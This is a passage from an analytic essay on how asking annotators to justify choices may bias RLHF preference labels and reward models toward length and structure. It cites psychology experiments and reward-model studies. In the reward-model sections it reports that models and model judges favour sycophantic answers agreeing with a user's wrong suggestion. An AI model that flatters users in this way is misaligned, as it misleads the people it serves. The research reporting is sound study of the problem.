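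An annotator can usually tell from the guidelines roughly what her reviewer wants. If they emphasize completeness, she can choose the response with more sections and expect approval without much thought. Conformity is sometimes the aim, since guidelines that ask for accuracy should make annotators look for errors. Guidelines rarely settle which of two responses is better, so she still has to think about close cases, but she may settle them by guessing the reviewer's taste. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, found that accountability could lead people to stress information acceptable to those they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

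A project judges annotators' process when its reviewers check whether the explanation fits the responses. If it instead scores annotators by how often they match the majority, it judges outcomes and rewards them for predicting their colleagues' choices. An annotator who prefers the tactful reply but expects most others to choose the checklist then has a reason to choose the checklist, however carefully she read both.

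Advance notice is the easiest condition to meet, because an annotator knows by the second pair at the latest that she will have to give reasons. It still matters whether she chooses before she writes them. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had already committed to a position mostly used their thinking to defend it. A justification written after the choice may therefore be a one-sided case for it, and the annotator is less likely to realize as she writes that she chose wrongly.

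### Careful attention to irrelevant details

Even under good conditions, thinking harder can make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants read only this. Others also read details that a separate group had rated useless for predicting grades, for example that Robert was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. Before reading any of the information, half of the participants learned to expect a recorded interview about how they had used it.

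The useless facts pulled everyone's predictions toward the average of 3.0, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Among participants who did not expect an interview, the typical distance from the average fell from 0.58 grade points to 0.32. Among those who expected one, it fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so they made almost no use of the one fact that mattered. A second task, about a psychotherapy patient, produced the same pattern.

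Caution alone does not explain this, because accountable participants made bolder predictions than the others when the additional facts were useful and supported the same conclusion. They used more of whatever they had read, useful or not. For example, one wrote in their notes that Robert's short relationships suggested emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality.

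An annotator who expects a review could treat surface features in the same way. She might read a table as a sign of rigor, or five links as a sign of research, because she is trying to take everything into account. Dilution alone would produce more near-ties, as rating every attribute would. It would favor the longer response only if most of the irrelevant details counted in that response's favor, as often happens when one response has headings, links and a disclaimer and the other has four plain sentences.

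Studies of students may exaggerate this danger. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that earlier studies of auditors found a dilution effect whose size did not change when the auditors were held accountable. Auditors are used to having other people check their work, and so are annotators who have worked on a project for months.

### Relevance and taste

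The search experiment had reference labels to check judgments against. One of the researchers judged 200 of the pages without seeing those labels and matched them on relevance 95% of the time. Comparisons between two pieces of code or two answers about drug interactions can be checked similarly, so the gain in accuracy could carry over to them. Condolence messages and short stories usually have no comparable reference, so the jam and poster experiments are a closer guide for them.

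The search task shows how a demand for evidence can favor one answer. A passage can prove that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page contains nothing useful. Workers who judged a page irrelevant sometimes pasted in unrelated text or wrote "N/A". McDonnell and colleagues considered this problem when they chose the form of the excerpts, and rejected single keywords partly because workers might start marking any page that contained the search term as relevant. They also considered asking for no excerpt for pages judged irrelevant but, as Kutlu and colleagues explain, worried that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

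So researchers who favor justifications also expect annotators' choices to depend partly on the form of the justification and the effort it takes. Preferring a response for what it leaves out, like the short reply to the bereaved user, is hard to justify in much the same way as judging a page irrelevant.

### What higher agreement means

When there are no reference answers, projects often use agreement between annotators as a sign of quality. In the search experiment, agreement and accuracy rose together, but agreement was much higher than accuracy. With only two possible answers, a kappa of 0.61 means that pairs of workers agreed at least 80% of the time. Each worker was right only 65% of the time, so they must often have agreed on the wrong answer.

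The researchers had seen a more extreme case in their pilot study of 70 pages. The workers agreed with one another and with a team member who judged the pages independently, but not with the reference labels. This high agreement did not show whether the workers or the labels were right. The team never found out why they differed and switched to another set of reference labels for the main study.

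Asking for reasons could also raise agreement by giving everyone the same shortcut. McDonnell and colleagues expected workers to choose similar excerpts partly because each would take one of the first plausible passages on the page. With AI responses, the equivalent might be the first difference that is easy to describe. If ten annotators compare the replies to the bereaved user without giving reasons, and six choose the tactful one, two annotators picked at random have a 47% chance of agreeing. If all ten have to give reasons and nine choose the reply with the checklist, that chance rises to 80%, and the project's quality report looks much better.

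A reward model would also learn a stronger preference from the second result. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a six-to-four split puts the tactful reply about 0.4 points ahead, while a nine-to-one split puts the checklist about 2.2 points ahead. This would be an improvement if the nine annotators had noticed a real fault in the tactful reply. But if they had only found the checklist easier to defend, the model would have learned a stronger preference for the wrong reply.

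## The view that length and style biases come mainly from elsewhere

Unlike the first two views, the third holds that asking annotators for a reason makes little difference, because biases toward length and style appear even when no reason is required. Annotators may simply like detail. A reward model may also learn to rely on length because length is easy to detect and often accompanies a better answer. If this is right, a team that stops asking for justifications will still get a model that adds headings where they don't belong, such as in letters of condolence.

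*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward scores rose with length whether the preference labels came from human annotators, upvotes on a technical forum, or automatically generated pairs. People who upvote an answer don't have to explain why, so length bias doesn't require justifications, though justifications could still make it worse.

### Length in human choices

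Researchers noticed the effect of length early. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Annotators usually preferred these summaries to ones people had written, but the models' summaries were also longer. To account for length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each choice from the summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the preference between summaries of equal length. The estimated preference for the models' summaries was about 5 percentage points lower, but annotators would still have chosen the larger model's summary about 65% of the time.

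The project paid annotators by the hour rather than by the pair, so haste is a less likely explanation for their preference for longer summaries, although they did have to meet a minimum speed. They also had to read closely, because they wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post. That meant they were writing before they chose, though not to justify a preference. The website also had room for them to explain their decisions. The study therefore shows a length effect among careful annotators who sometimes gave reasons, but it can't show what they would have chosen if they had written nothing.

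Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes closer to testing what annotators prefer when they don't have to give reasons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the task as choosing the more helpful and honest of two responses, with no mention of written reasons in that description. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that the chosen responses in this dataset were longer by an average of only 2.87 words, or 16 characters. Giving a reward model the length of each response as an extra input raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 75%, so length helped predict people's choices, but only a little.

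Such a small difference counts against the view that annotators' own habits explain most of the bias. But the average may hide a stronger preference, because HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a short refusal can be the better response to those.

Other datasets lean further toward longer responses. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on data in which the chosen response was longer in around 60% of pairs. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen responses were generally longer across 14 commonly used preference datasets. Neither comparison separates the data by whether annotators had to justify their choices.

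Chatbot Arena's style-controlled rankings apply the idea of holding length constant to public votes. They try to separate the quality of a model's answers from their presentation, so a model that ranks lower under style control probably won some votes through presentation. The rankings cannot show whether voters were wrong to care about presentation, or how they would have voted if they had been required to explain their choices, because the method only adjusts votes already cast.

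### When the model's bias is stronger than people's

A reward model can have a stronger bias than the people whose choices it is meant to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this in four reward models and three model judges for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

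Ordinary responses differ in many ways, so the researchers made pairs that were meant to differ in only one. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase one feature, for example by turning a paragraph about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers took the majority vote.

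On average across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement varied a lot between features:

- **Length:** The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas the human majority chose it in 33.7%.
- **Structure:** The models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People liked it about as often, and the disagreement was only 12.6%.
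- **Jargon:** The models favored the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs.
- **Vagueness:** The models favored the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs, and again disagreed with people more than half the time.
- **Sycophancy:** People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models did so slightly less often. The model judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

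When people judged the same pairs, they chose the shorter version most of the time, so the reward models' bias toward length can't have come only from a human preference for padding. The extra bias must have entered somewhere between people's judgments and the models' scores.

The models probably exaggerated weak patterns in their training data. Different people had labeled that data, but they do not seem to have had a strong preference for length that the new judges lacked. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that the correlation between length and choice was about the same as among the new judges. Where only one response was a list, the recorded choice favored it 65.5% of the time, and where only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

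The summarization project provides a cleaner comparison, because its reward model learned from annotators in the same project. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to edit summaries to improve them, then had other annotators compare the edited and original versions. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher about as often as people preferred it when the edit had made the summary longer (89.2% of the time, compared with 88.6% for people), but less often when the edit had made it shorter (66.0%, compared with 76.2%).

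The 39.4% figure needs careful interpretation because the human annotators often disagreed with one another. On the researchers' measure of agreement, a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Agreement on length was 71.9%, below the 75% that three people tossing coins would average. The option of voting for a tie probably lowered agreement, but most of the majorities on length must have been narrow. Some disagreement between the models and the majority is therefore noise, although noise alone would not make people favor the shorter version so consistently.

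The rewriting also sometimes changed more than one feature. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about exercise adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, a point about cortisol, and some heavier vocabulary. A person who rejected it might have disliked the vocabulary more than the length.

The study's human judges also had to justify their choices. For four of the five features, the researchers recruited participants online, asked them to pick a response and then explain the choice, and warned that they could not accept submissions without enough detail. For the fifth, vagueness, three of the researchers judged the responses under the same instructions. The study therefore compares models only with people who gave reasons.

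This makes its length result more relevant to the first view, because if having to justify a choice always pushed people toward longer responses, these judges should have chosen more of them. The longer version was usually padded, so they may have found "repetitive" or "wordy" an easy reason to write. Their preference for lists fits the first view better, since lists are among the easiest features to point to. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from either result what the requirement did. The models' training data has a similar problem because it includes HelpSteer2's justified choices.

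Some of the bias can be removed without asking annotators for anything new. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that kept the chosen response but rewrote the rejected one to include an unwanted feature, to teach the model not to reward it. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, which is well within the margin of error. Disagreement on structure and sycophancy rose slightly.

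### What has changed in newer reward models

Developers now know about length bias and train against it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see whether this has worked. Four were recent, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, they used school math problems, because a correct solution stays correct when someone pads it. Each problem had a wrong solution of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A model without length bias should rank the two correct solutions above the wrong one equally often. DeBERTa had the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but often picked the correct one when the padded version was used. Several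 of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

The claim that reward models simply favor long answers is therefore out of date, but newer models' scores can still rise with length in ordinary use. *PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, used a reward model to choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because the longest response may also have been the most complete.

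Other biases have been more persistent. All five models in the study by Fein and colleagues scored a wrong answer stated plainly above the same answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. If fear of blame had strongly affected the labels behind these models, one might expect the models to reward caution, but they penalized it, at least on questions with a known answer.

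The models also remained sycophantic. The researchers took questions that each model could answer correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then favored the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI did so 58% of the time, nearly as often as DeBERTa.

The strongest evidence for the third view comes from biases that no annotator could plausibly have introduced while looking for a reason. The reward models' scores depended partly on where the correct answer stood in a list of options, which nobody would give as a reason for choosing it. Scores also correlated with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing compared with that of other models, a resemblance that an annotator would struggle to notice, let alone cite. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

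These biases show that training can produce unwanted preferences even without justifications. But length bias may not arise in the same way, since annotators can see length and easily put it into words.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from inside the models. For length, for example, they found the direction in a model's activations that best separated padded solutions from concise ones, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. This reduced the length, hedging and position biases with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones. A team could correct for length in this way without knowing whether the bias came from annotators' habits, their justifications or the model. But the correction would not restore any votes a tactful reply lost because annotators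 had to justify their choices.

### When a longer answer is better

Sometimes the extra length is worth having. In the summarization project, for example, annotators gave the first three sentences of a news article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and gave the official summary, which was a third shorter, 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the first score to 5.68, so most of the gap seemed to come from length.

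Stiennon and colleagues then read the annotators' explanations for 20 comparisons in which they strongly preferred the opening sentences, and found that the explanations made sense. Thirteen of the 20 official summaries left out a key point, and ten included information that was not in the article. A statistical adjustment for length would have treated some of these good reasons as bias. The explanations helped the researchers tell the two apart, so justifications are useful even on the third view.

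How much people value length also depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) suggest that people tend to want detail when they ask "explain to me like I'm five", but a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. In their experiments on the WebGPT dataset, a standard reward model agreed with human choices 62.2% of the time, and its scores correlated with length at 0.51. Two existing methods for removing length bias brought the correlation slightly below zero but lowered agreement to 59.1% and 57.9%.

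Their own method gives each response a quality score and a length score, and weights the length score according to the prompt. Agreement rose to 63.2%, while the overall correlation with length was close to zero. The policy trained with this reward model wrote answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the standard model. GPT-4o chose the new policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the other policy's in 28%, though GPT-4o may have its own length biases.

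Bu and colleagues interpret the lower agreement of the older methods as a sign that those methods remove legitimate preferences for length. But agreement could also be lower because the methods correct annotators' mistakes. If annotators sometimes chose a padded answer because they were in a hurry, or because it was easier to justify, a reward model that ranks the concise answer higher will be marked wrong. Agreement with the original labels cannot distinguish a legitimate preference from a biased one. Dividing the data into questions where length matters and questions where it doesn't does not solve this problem, because the researchers did so by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, which relies on the same labels. It would be better to ask independent readers which questions need a long answer.

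*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents another method of correcting for length but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of it. Zero correlation with length is therefore a poor target. It would be more useful to know whether readers with enough time still prefer the longer response after checking what the extra words contain.

### Why justifications could still matter

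A bias that exists without justifications can still grow or shrink when annotators have to justify their choices. Suppose that annotators compare pairs of equally good responses and choose the longer one 55% of the time when they give no justification. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score the longer response about 0.20 points higher. If requiring justifications raises the figure to 60%, the difference roughly doubles, to about 0.41, even though annotators would have cast most of the votes for the longer response anyway. If the requirement instead lowers the figure to 50% because annotators read more carefully, the reward for length disappears.

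Evidence that models exaggerate patterns in their training data also supports the third view less than it seems to, because it fits the first view too. If models do this, annotators don't need a strong bias for the model to acquire one, but a small shift caused by justifications could also affect the model more than it affects the labels, which is the risk described in the first view.

HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 apparently differed in whether they required annotators to give reasons, but comparing them will not show how much that requirement contributes to length and style biases, because the two projects also used different prompts, responses, annotators and guidelines.

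The third view also barely covers qualities that are hard to name. Researchers can count words and detect lists in thousands of responses, so they know roughly how much these features affect choices and scores, but they have no comparable measure of tact. Having to justify their choices might make annotators choose the tactful reply to the bereaved user less often, even if it didn't change how much they favored long responses. If the two replies were similar in length, measuring length bias would not reveal this change.

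## When giving reasons changes a choice

Whether asking for justifications could make fewer annotators choose the tactful reply depends first on how reliably giving reasons changes people's preferences. The jam and poster experiments found large changes but were too small to measure the effect precisely. Other psychologists have reported that deliberating lowers agreement with experts on other kinds of judgment, which makes it less likely that the jam result was a fluke. But these reports don't show how large the effect would be if several hundred people tasted the jams again.

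Wilson and Schooler concluded only that some choices are better left unexamined. As The MIT Press Reader points out, their study has since become a popular proof that too much thinking is bad. A bolder claim, that people choose better after being distracted than after deliberating, has not held up. It came from an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people a jumble of facts about four cars. Some then thought about their choice for a few minutes, while others solved anagrams. The best car was chosen by 60% of the anagram group and 25% of the group that deliberated, which is no better than chance. When another Dutch team tested almost 400 people under a wide range of conditions, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated.

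This counts against the idea that longer thought is harmful in itself. If having to justify a choice damages labels, the cause is more likely to be the search for something to write than the extra minute spent on the pair. The car experiments do not refute the jam study, because they compared thinking with distraction and did not test writing reasons.

### A large replication of a related effect

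Schooler, who worked with Wilson on the jam study, had earlier found that describing something in words could interfere with memory of it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In an experiment he published with Engstler-Schooler in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, and the other half listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup.

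Later studies found smaller effects. A meta-analysis in 2001 put the drop at about 12%, which may have been too high because journals seemed to have favored studies that found an effect. In *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using Schooler's original video and a procedure he helped plan. Participants watched the 44-second robbery, spent five minutes either describing the robber or naming countries and capitals, worked on a crossword for 20 minutes, and then looked at eight faces. Describing the robber made people only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him.

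However, the plan put the tasks in the wrong order. In the best-known version of the original experiment, people did the crossword first and wrote the description just before they saw the lineup. One laboratory noticed the error, and before analyzing any results, Alogna and colleagues decided to rerun the experiment in the original order. Twenty-two laboratories took part, and this time the drop was 16 points.

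Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but it is about two-thirds as large as first reported, and much smaller when time passes between the description and the test. If the poster result shrank in the same proportion, the gap between the groups would fall from 31 points to about 20. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that drop, but it gives a rough sense of how large the effect might be in a larger test.

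The timing in annotation is closer to the version with the larger drop, because an annotator usually writes her reasons and makes her choice within a few minutes. In other respects, memory for faces is a weak guide to judging text. The participants had to recognize a face from memory, whereas an annotator can reread both responses. Their task also had a right answer, and they were describing a face rather than explaining a preference.

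A face is also much harder to put into words than a piece of text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, treat overshadowing as a sign that language loses detail when it compresses what people see. An annotator who objects to a wrong date loses no detail, because she can copy the date into her justification. Her impression that a reply is kind may be harder to describe, as a face is. She can quote the sentence that gave her the impression, but a reviewer may not see from the quotation what was kind about it.

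### Explaining compared with thinking aloud

Psychologists who study problem-solving often ask people to talk while they work, so they need to know whether talking changes the result. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that this depends on what people are asked to say. If they only voice the thoughts they are already having, they should perform as well as they would in silence. If they have to explain themselves or describe something in particular, they must come up with information they might not otherwise have considered, and this can change how they do the task. Ericsson (2002) applied the same distinction to verbal overshadowing.

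An annotator thinking aloud about the replies to the bereaved user might say, "Headings, checklist, okay. Oh, that's a nice way to put it." If she has to write a justification instead, she must finish a sentence that begins "This response is better because", and she may have to look for a reason that played no part in her reaction.

A meta-analysis of 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, supports the distinction. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). Describing or explaining one's thoughts did change performance, and people who had to explain themselves did better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

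A written justification is a form of explanation, so this is good evidence that asking for one can affect what an annotator decides. The effect was an improvement, which also supports the second view. The studies measured performance on tasks such as solving problems, where a researcher can tell a better answer from a worse one, as with checking a proof or a drug interaction. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that even a changed attitude could be more informed and less impulsive than the original.

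Some researchers doubt that thinking aloud is always harmless. Their evidence comes mainly from face recognition and from insight puzzles, which people seem to solve without steps they can report. If annotators judge tone in a similar way, thinking aloud could affect their choices too.

Reasons given as numbers may have less effect. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, by Newell and Shanks, describes an experiment in which people learned to predict an outcome from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. A further experiment found that these ratings did not change how accurate the predictions were. This seems to conflict with the course study, where rating every attribute did affect choices. The course study is the closer match for annotation, though, because its students rated before choosing, as HelpSteer's annotators did, and nobody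 told them whether they were right.

Even if accuracy stayed the same, choices could have changed, because the ratings could have caused as many new mistakes as they prevented. For the same reason, a project that checks its labels only for overall accuracy could miss a shift from preferring tactful replies to preferring long ones.

### How easily people can describe what they like

Yamada (2009) tested more directly whether ease of description matters by having people choose between a representational painting and an abstract one. Most people find it easier to talk about a painting of recognizable things than about an abstract one.

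Some participants had to explain what they liked about the paintings, and this moved their choices toward the representational one. Others had to explain what they disliked, which moved their choices toward the abstract one, according to First Things' *The Painted Word*. Yamada attributes both shifts to the representational painting being easier to talk about, which helped it when people looked for merits and hurt it when they looked for faults.

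This refines the first view by suggesting that the effect of an easily described feature depends on the question. The reply with the checklist has an advantage when annotators explain what is good about the better response, but the checklist and headings are easy to criticize when they explain what is wrong with the worse one. Many projects ask for both strengths and weaknesses, so the two effects may partly cancel out. Yamada's result concerns paintings, but it gives a reason to doubt that every request for a justification adds to length bias.

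Knowledge of the subject also seems to matter. In another experiment, art novices and art experts rated figurative and abstract works, and some of them had to give reasons. Giving reasons lowered the novices' ratings of the abstract works but not of the figurative ones, and it made no difference to the experts' ratings.

One explanation is that experts have words for what they respond to. The MIT Press Reader makes this point about the trained jam tasters, whose vocabulary lets them draw fine distinctions. But Yamada told The Psychologist that a large vocabulary can make things worse when people don't know why they like something, because they can more easily invent a plausible reason. Both can be true, since words help when they describe what actually caused the preference and mislead otherwise.

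Annotation guidelines tend to supply words for only some qualities of tone and style. After a month on a project, an annotator may readily use "comprehensive", "well structured" and "verbose" but still have no good word for what makes a condolence message kind. Her experience would help her write justifications faster, but it wouldn't give her an art expert's ability to explain her preferences. A programmer comparing two pieces of code has learned words for the faults that matter, such as a race condition or a missing check for empty input. Asking for reasons should therefore do less harm in specialist work than in general conversation.

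The same researchers also found that after novices gave reasons for liking or disliking one abstract work, their judgment of a second work changed too, although nobody had asked them to explain that one. The researchers had suspected that looking for reasons gets people into the habit of judging things part by part. This result fits that idea better than the idea that the effect comes entirely from the particular reasons people give.

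Annotators judge pair after pair, so a habit of this kind could affect far more labels than those that come with a justification. In Community Alignment, annotators may have had the next explanation in mind even when judging the pairs that have no explanation, so those comparisons may not show what people choose when they don't have to explain themselves. If so, comparing the labels with and without explanations would make the effect of justifying look smaller than it is.

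### Changing what annotators have in mind

A recent experiment comes closer to annotation because its participants labeled text and wrote justifications. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether annotators judge possible hate speech differently after reflecting on their own lives. They recruited 104 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had each person label ten short posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers wrote the posts to be ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

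Sixty of the participants first read about a local conflict, such as a heated town meeting about housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot asked up to five questions about their background and experience. A language model then turned the conversation into a short first-person story, which participants could reread as they worked. The other 44 went straight to the posts. Everyone rated how harmful each post was on a five-point scale and wrote at least 50 words explaining the rating.

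The conversation changed the reasons people gave. Two coders read 240 of the justifications, from 24 participants. Of those written without the conversation, 40.8% relied only on the literal wording of the post, compared with 12.5% of those written after it. The share that drew on the annotator's own position, such as a personal memory or group membership, rose from 20.8% to 50.8%.

The average harm rating also rose, from 2.78 without the conversation to 3.12 with it, and the share of posts rated "clearly harmful" rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. Annotators agreed less with one another. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone gives a post the same label and about 2.3 bits when all five labels are equally common. Average entropy rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits.

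Some of the increase in harm ratings may have come from participants guessing the study's purpose and trying to help. Munir and colleagues counter that this would have pushed everyone toward the same answer, whereas agreement fell. Their argument works well for the posts about gender, where the average rating barely moved but the labels became much more spread out. It is weaker for the posts about religion, where the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, as one would expect if participants had all made the same guess.

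The experiment shows that labels can change when annotators have something different in mind as they judge, which the first view requires. The change was fairly large, a third of a point on a five-point scale, but the researchers chose posts on which background was especially likely to matter and describe their results as an upper limit. Both groups had to write justifications, so the experiment does not test whether having to justify a label changes it.

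The people who skipped the conversation saw the same instructions for the justification, which invited them to mention any part of their identity, values or experience that had affected their reading. They seldom did, and in the sample none of them mentioned belonging to a group. The invitation was apparently not enough to make people think of personal reasons, so dropping HelpSteer3's rule against first-person phrases might not have produced many more such reasons.

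Even after the conversation, about 44% of the justifications had no visible connection to the annotator's story, and these drew on personal experience only slightly more often than the other group's did. Two of the twelve annotators whose justifications the coders read ended all ten of theirs with the same sentence. Asking annotators for personal reactions to draw out hard-to-name qualities would probably produce some stock phrases too.

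### Reading reasons instead of writing them

An annotator sometimes sees reasons she did not write. A project may show her a model's critique of each response, or she may ask a chatbot to draft her justification and read it before submitting her choice. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested how much such reasons influence people, using questions about everyday life that most adults can answer without help.

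They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument that each answer was plausible and another that it was implausible. People recruited through Prolific then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one of the arguments or both. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. These were the average ratings for the social questions:

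| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect. They lowered the average rating of correct answers by more than a point, although they added no facts about the situation and only drew attention to circumstances in which the answer might be wrong. For one of the general questions, GPT-4o generated the argument that a bedroom was an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because some people share theirs.

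The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so different participants could explain part of the difference. The comparison between arguments for and against does not have this problem, and it shows a gap of about one point for both correct and wrong answers.

The drop from 4.1 to 3.8 is harder to explain, because people found correct answers less plausible after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem less certain, since nobody would normally bother. Something similar could happen to an annotator who is sure that the short reply is kinder but can think of no better reason than "appropriate tone". The weak reason may make her less sure of her choice. The experiment did not test this, because its participants did not help produce the arguments.

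Palta and colleagues provide evidence from paid raters and written material that reasons can change a judgment once people have them in mind. But the raters were given the reasons, so the experiment does not show which ones people would have thought of themselves. Reading reasons may change people's judgments more than writing them does, because a reader can encounter an argument against her own view that she would never have thought of. But she can also dismiss someone else's argument more easily than one she has just written.

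The order in which annotators choose and justify matters more now that a chatbot can write their justifications. If an annotator chooses first and then asks the chatbot to defend her choice, her label probably won't change. If she pastes in both replies and asks which is better and why, she may adopt the chatbot's verdict along with its reasons. Her label would then reflect the chatbot's preferences, including any bias toward length or structure, but the project would record it as a human judgment.

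Neither Munir and colleagues nor Palta and colleagues compared people who had to justify a choice between two AI responses with people who did not. Together with the psychological experiments, their results make it likely that having to give reasons changes some choices, especially those involving qualities the annotator has no good words for. But we cannot tell from this evidence how many labels in a project such as HelpSteer3 would have been different without the requirement.

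## The features annotators name and the features that move them

Even if having to give reasons changes some choices, a reward model acquires the bias described in the first view only if those changes favor features that are easy to put into words. One test is to compare the features annotators mention in their justifications with the features that correlate with being chosen. A match would be weak evidence of this bias, since annotators who mention length may simply like long answers. It would be more informative to find that annotators consistently favor a feature they almost never mention, because the search for something to write is unlikely to cause that preference.

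This evidence is also indirect. It consists of written justifications and correlations in people's choices, and language models did much of the classifying.

### What HelpSteer2 told its annotators

HelpSteer2 is the best place to start because Wang and colleagues published both the annotators' justifications and their guidelines. Annotators first rated both responses on five attributes, including verbosity. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, and explained their choice in a free-text box.

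Under the guidelines, she had to weigh four things in order: instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity. Even if the prompt didn't ask for a particular format, she was supposed to prefer the better-formatted response. Under clarity, she was supposed to penalize irrelevant information. If the responses were otherwise tied, she was supposed to slightly prefer the shorter one. The list didn't include tone, so an annotator who liked the tactful reply to the bereaved user would have had to argue that it was clearer or, in a phrase from the entry on clarity, "generally better written".

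One published example shows how these rules work together. The prompt asks the model to describe photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it and how plants have adapted. The first response is about 250 words, with a numbered list of stages and bullet points for low and high light. The second covers the same three topics in about 120 words of plain paragraphs. The longer response is rated slightly better, with the justification that both are correct but the first has better style and formatting and gives additional facts.

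This verdict is reasonable, since a student might well prefer the longer answer. But only the shorter answer includes the point that temperature and carbon dioxide can limit photosynthesis however bright the light is, and the justification omits this. The rule about ties doesn't help the shorter answer either, because it applies only when an annotator finds no other difference, and a longer answer nearly always contains an extra fact she can cite.

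A second example, about renewable energy, also favors the slightly longer answer for its additional information. In a third, the longer answer loses because it gets respiration wrong and uses capital letters where the prompt asked for lower case. These examples show annotators that "additional facts" is an acceptable reason for a preference, but the full guidelines contain more examples, so the whole set may or may not have favored longer responses.

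### What the justifications mention

Wang and colleagues took one justification for each of 6,618 pairs and had a language model answer yes or no to questions such as whether the text discussed "how friendly the response(s) were". These are some of the results:

| What the justification discusses | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| How informative the responses are | 63.7% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
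| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Verbosity or succinctness | 23.6% |
| Truthfulness | 16.0% |
| Structure | 13.5% |
| How well supported the responses are | 13.3% |
| Stylistic factors (ten features of tone, such as humor) | 5.9% |
| Sycophantic factors (agreeing with the user or matching the user's style) | 1.4% |

Empathy, one of the ten features of tone, came up in 0.5% of justifications. Earlier research had found that tone and agreement influence people's choices, so Wang and colleagues take low figures like this one as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance.

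That may be right, but Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests another explanation, that annotators leave out influences they don't notice. They would naturally also leave out influences they can't defend, since most people wouldn't tell a reviewer they preferred a response because it agreed with the user.

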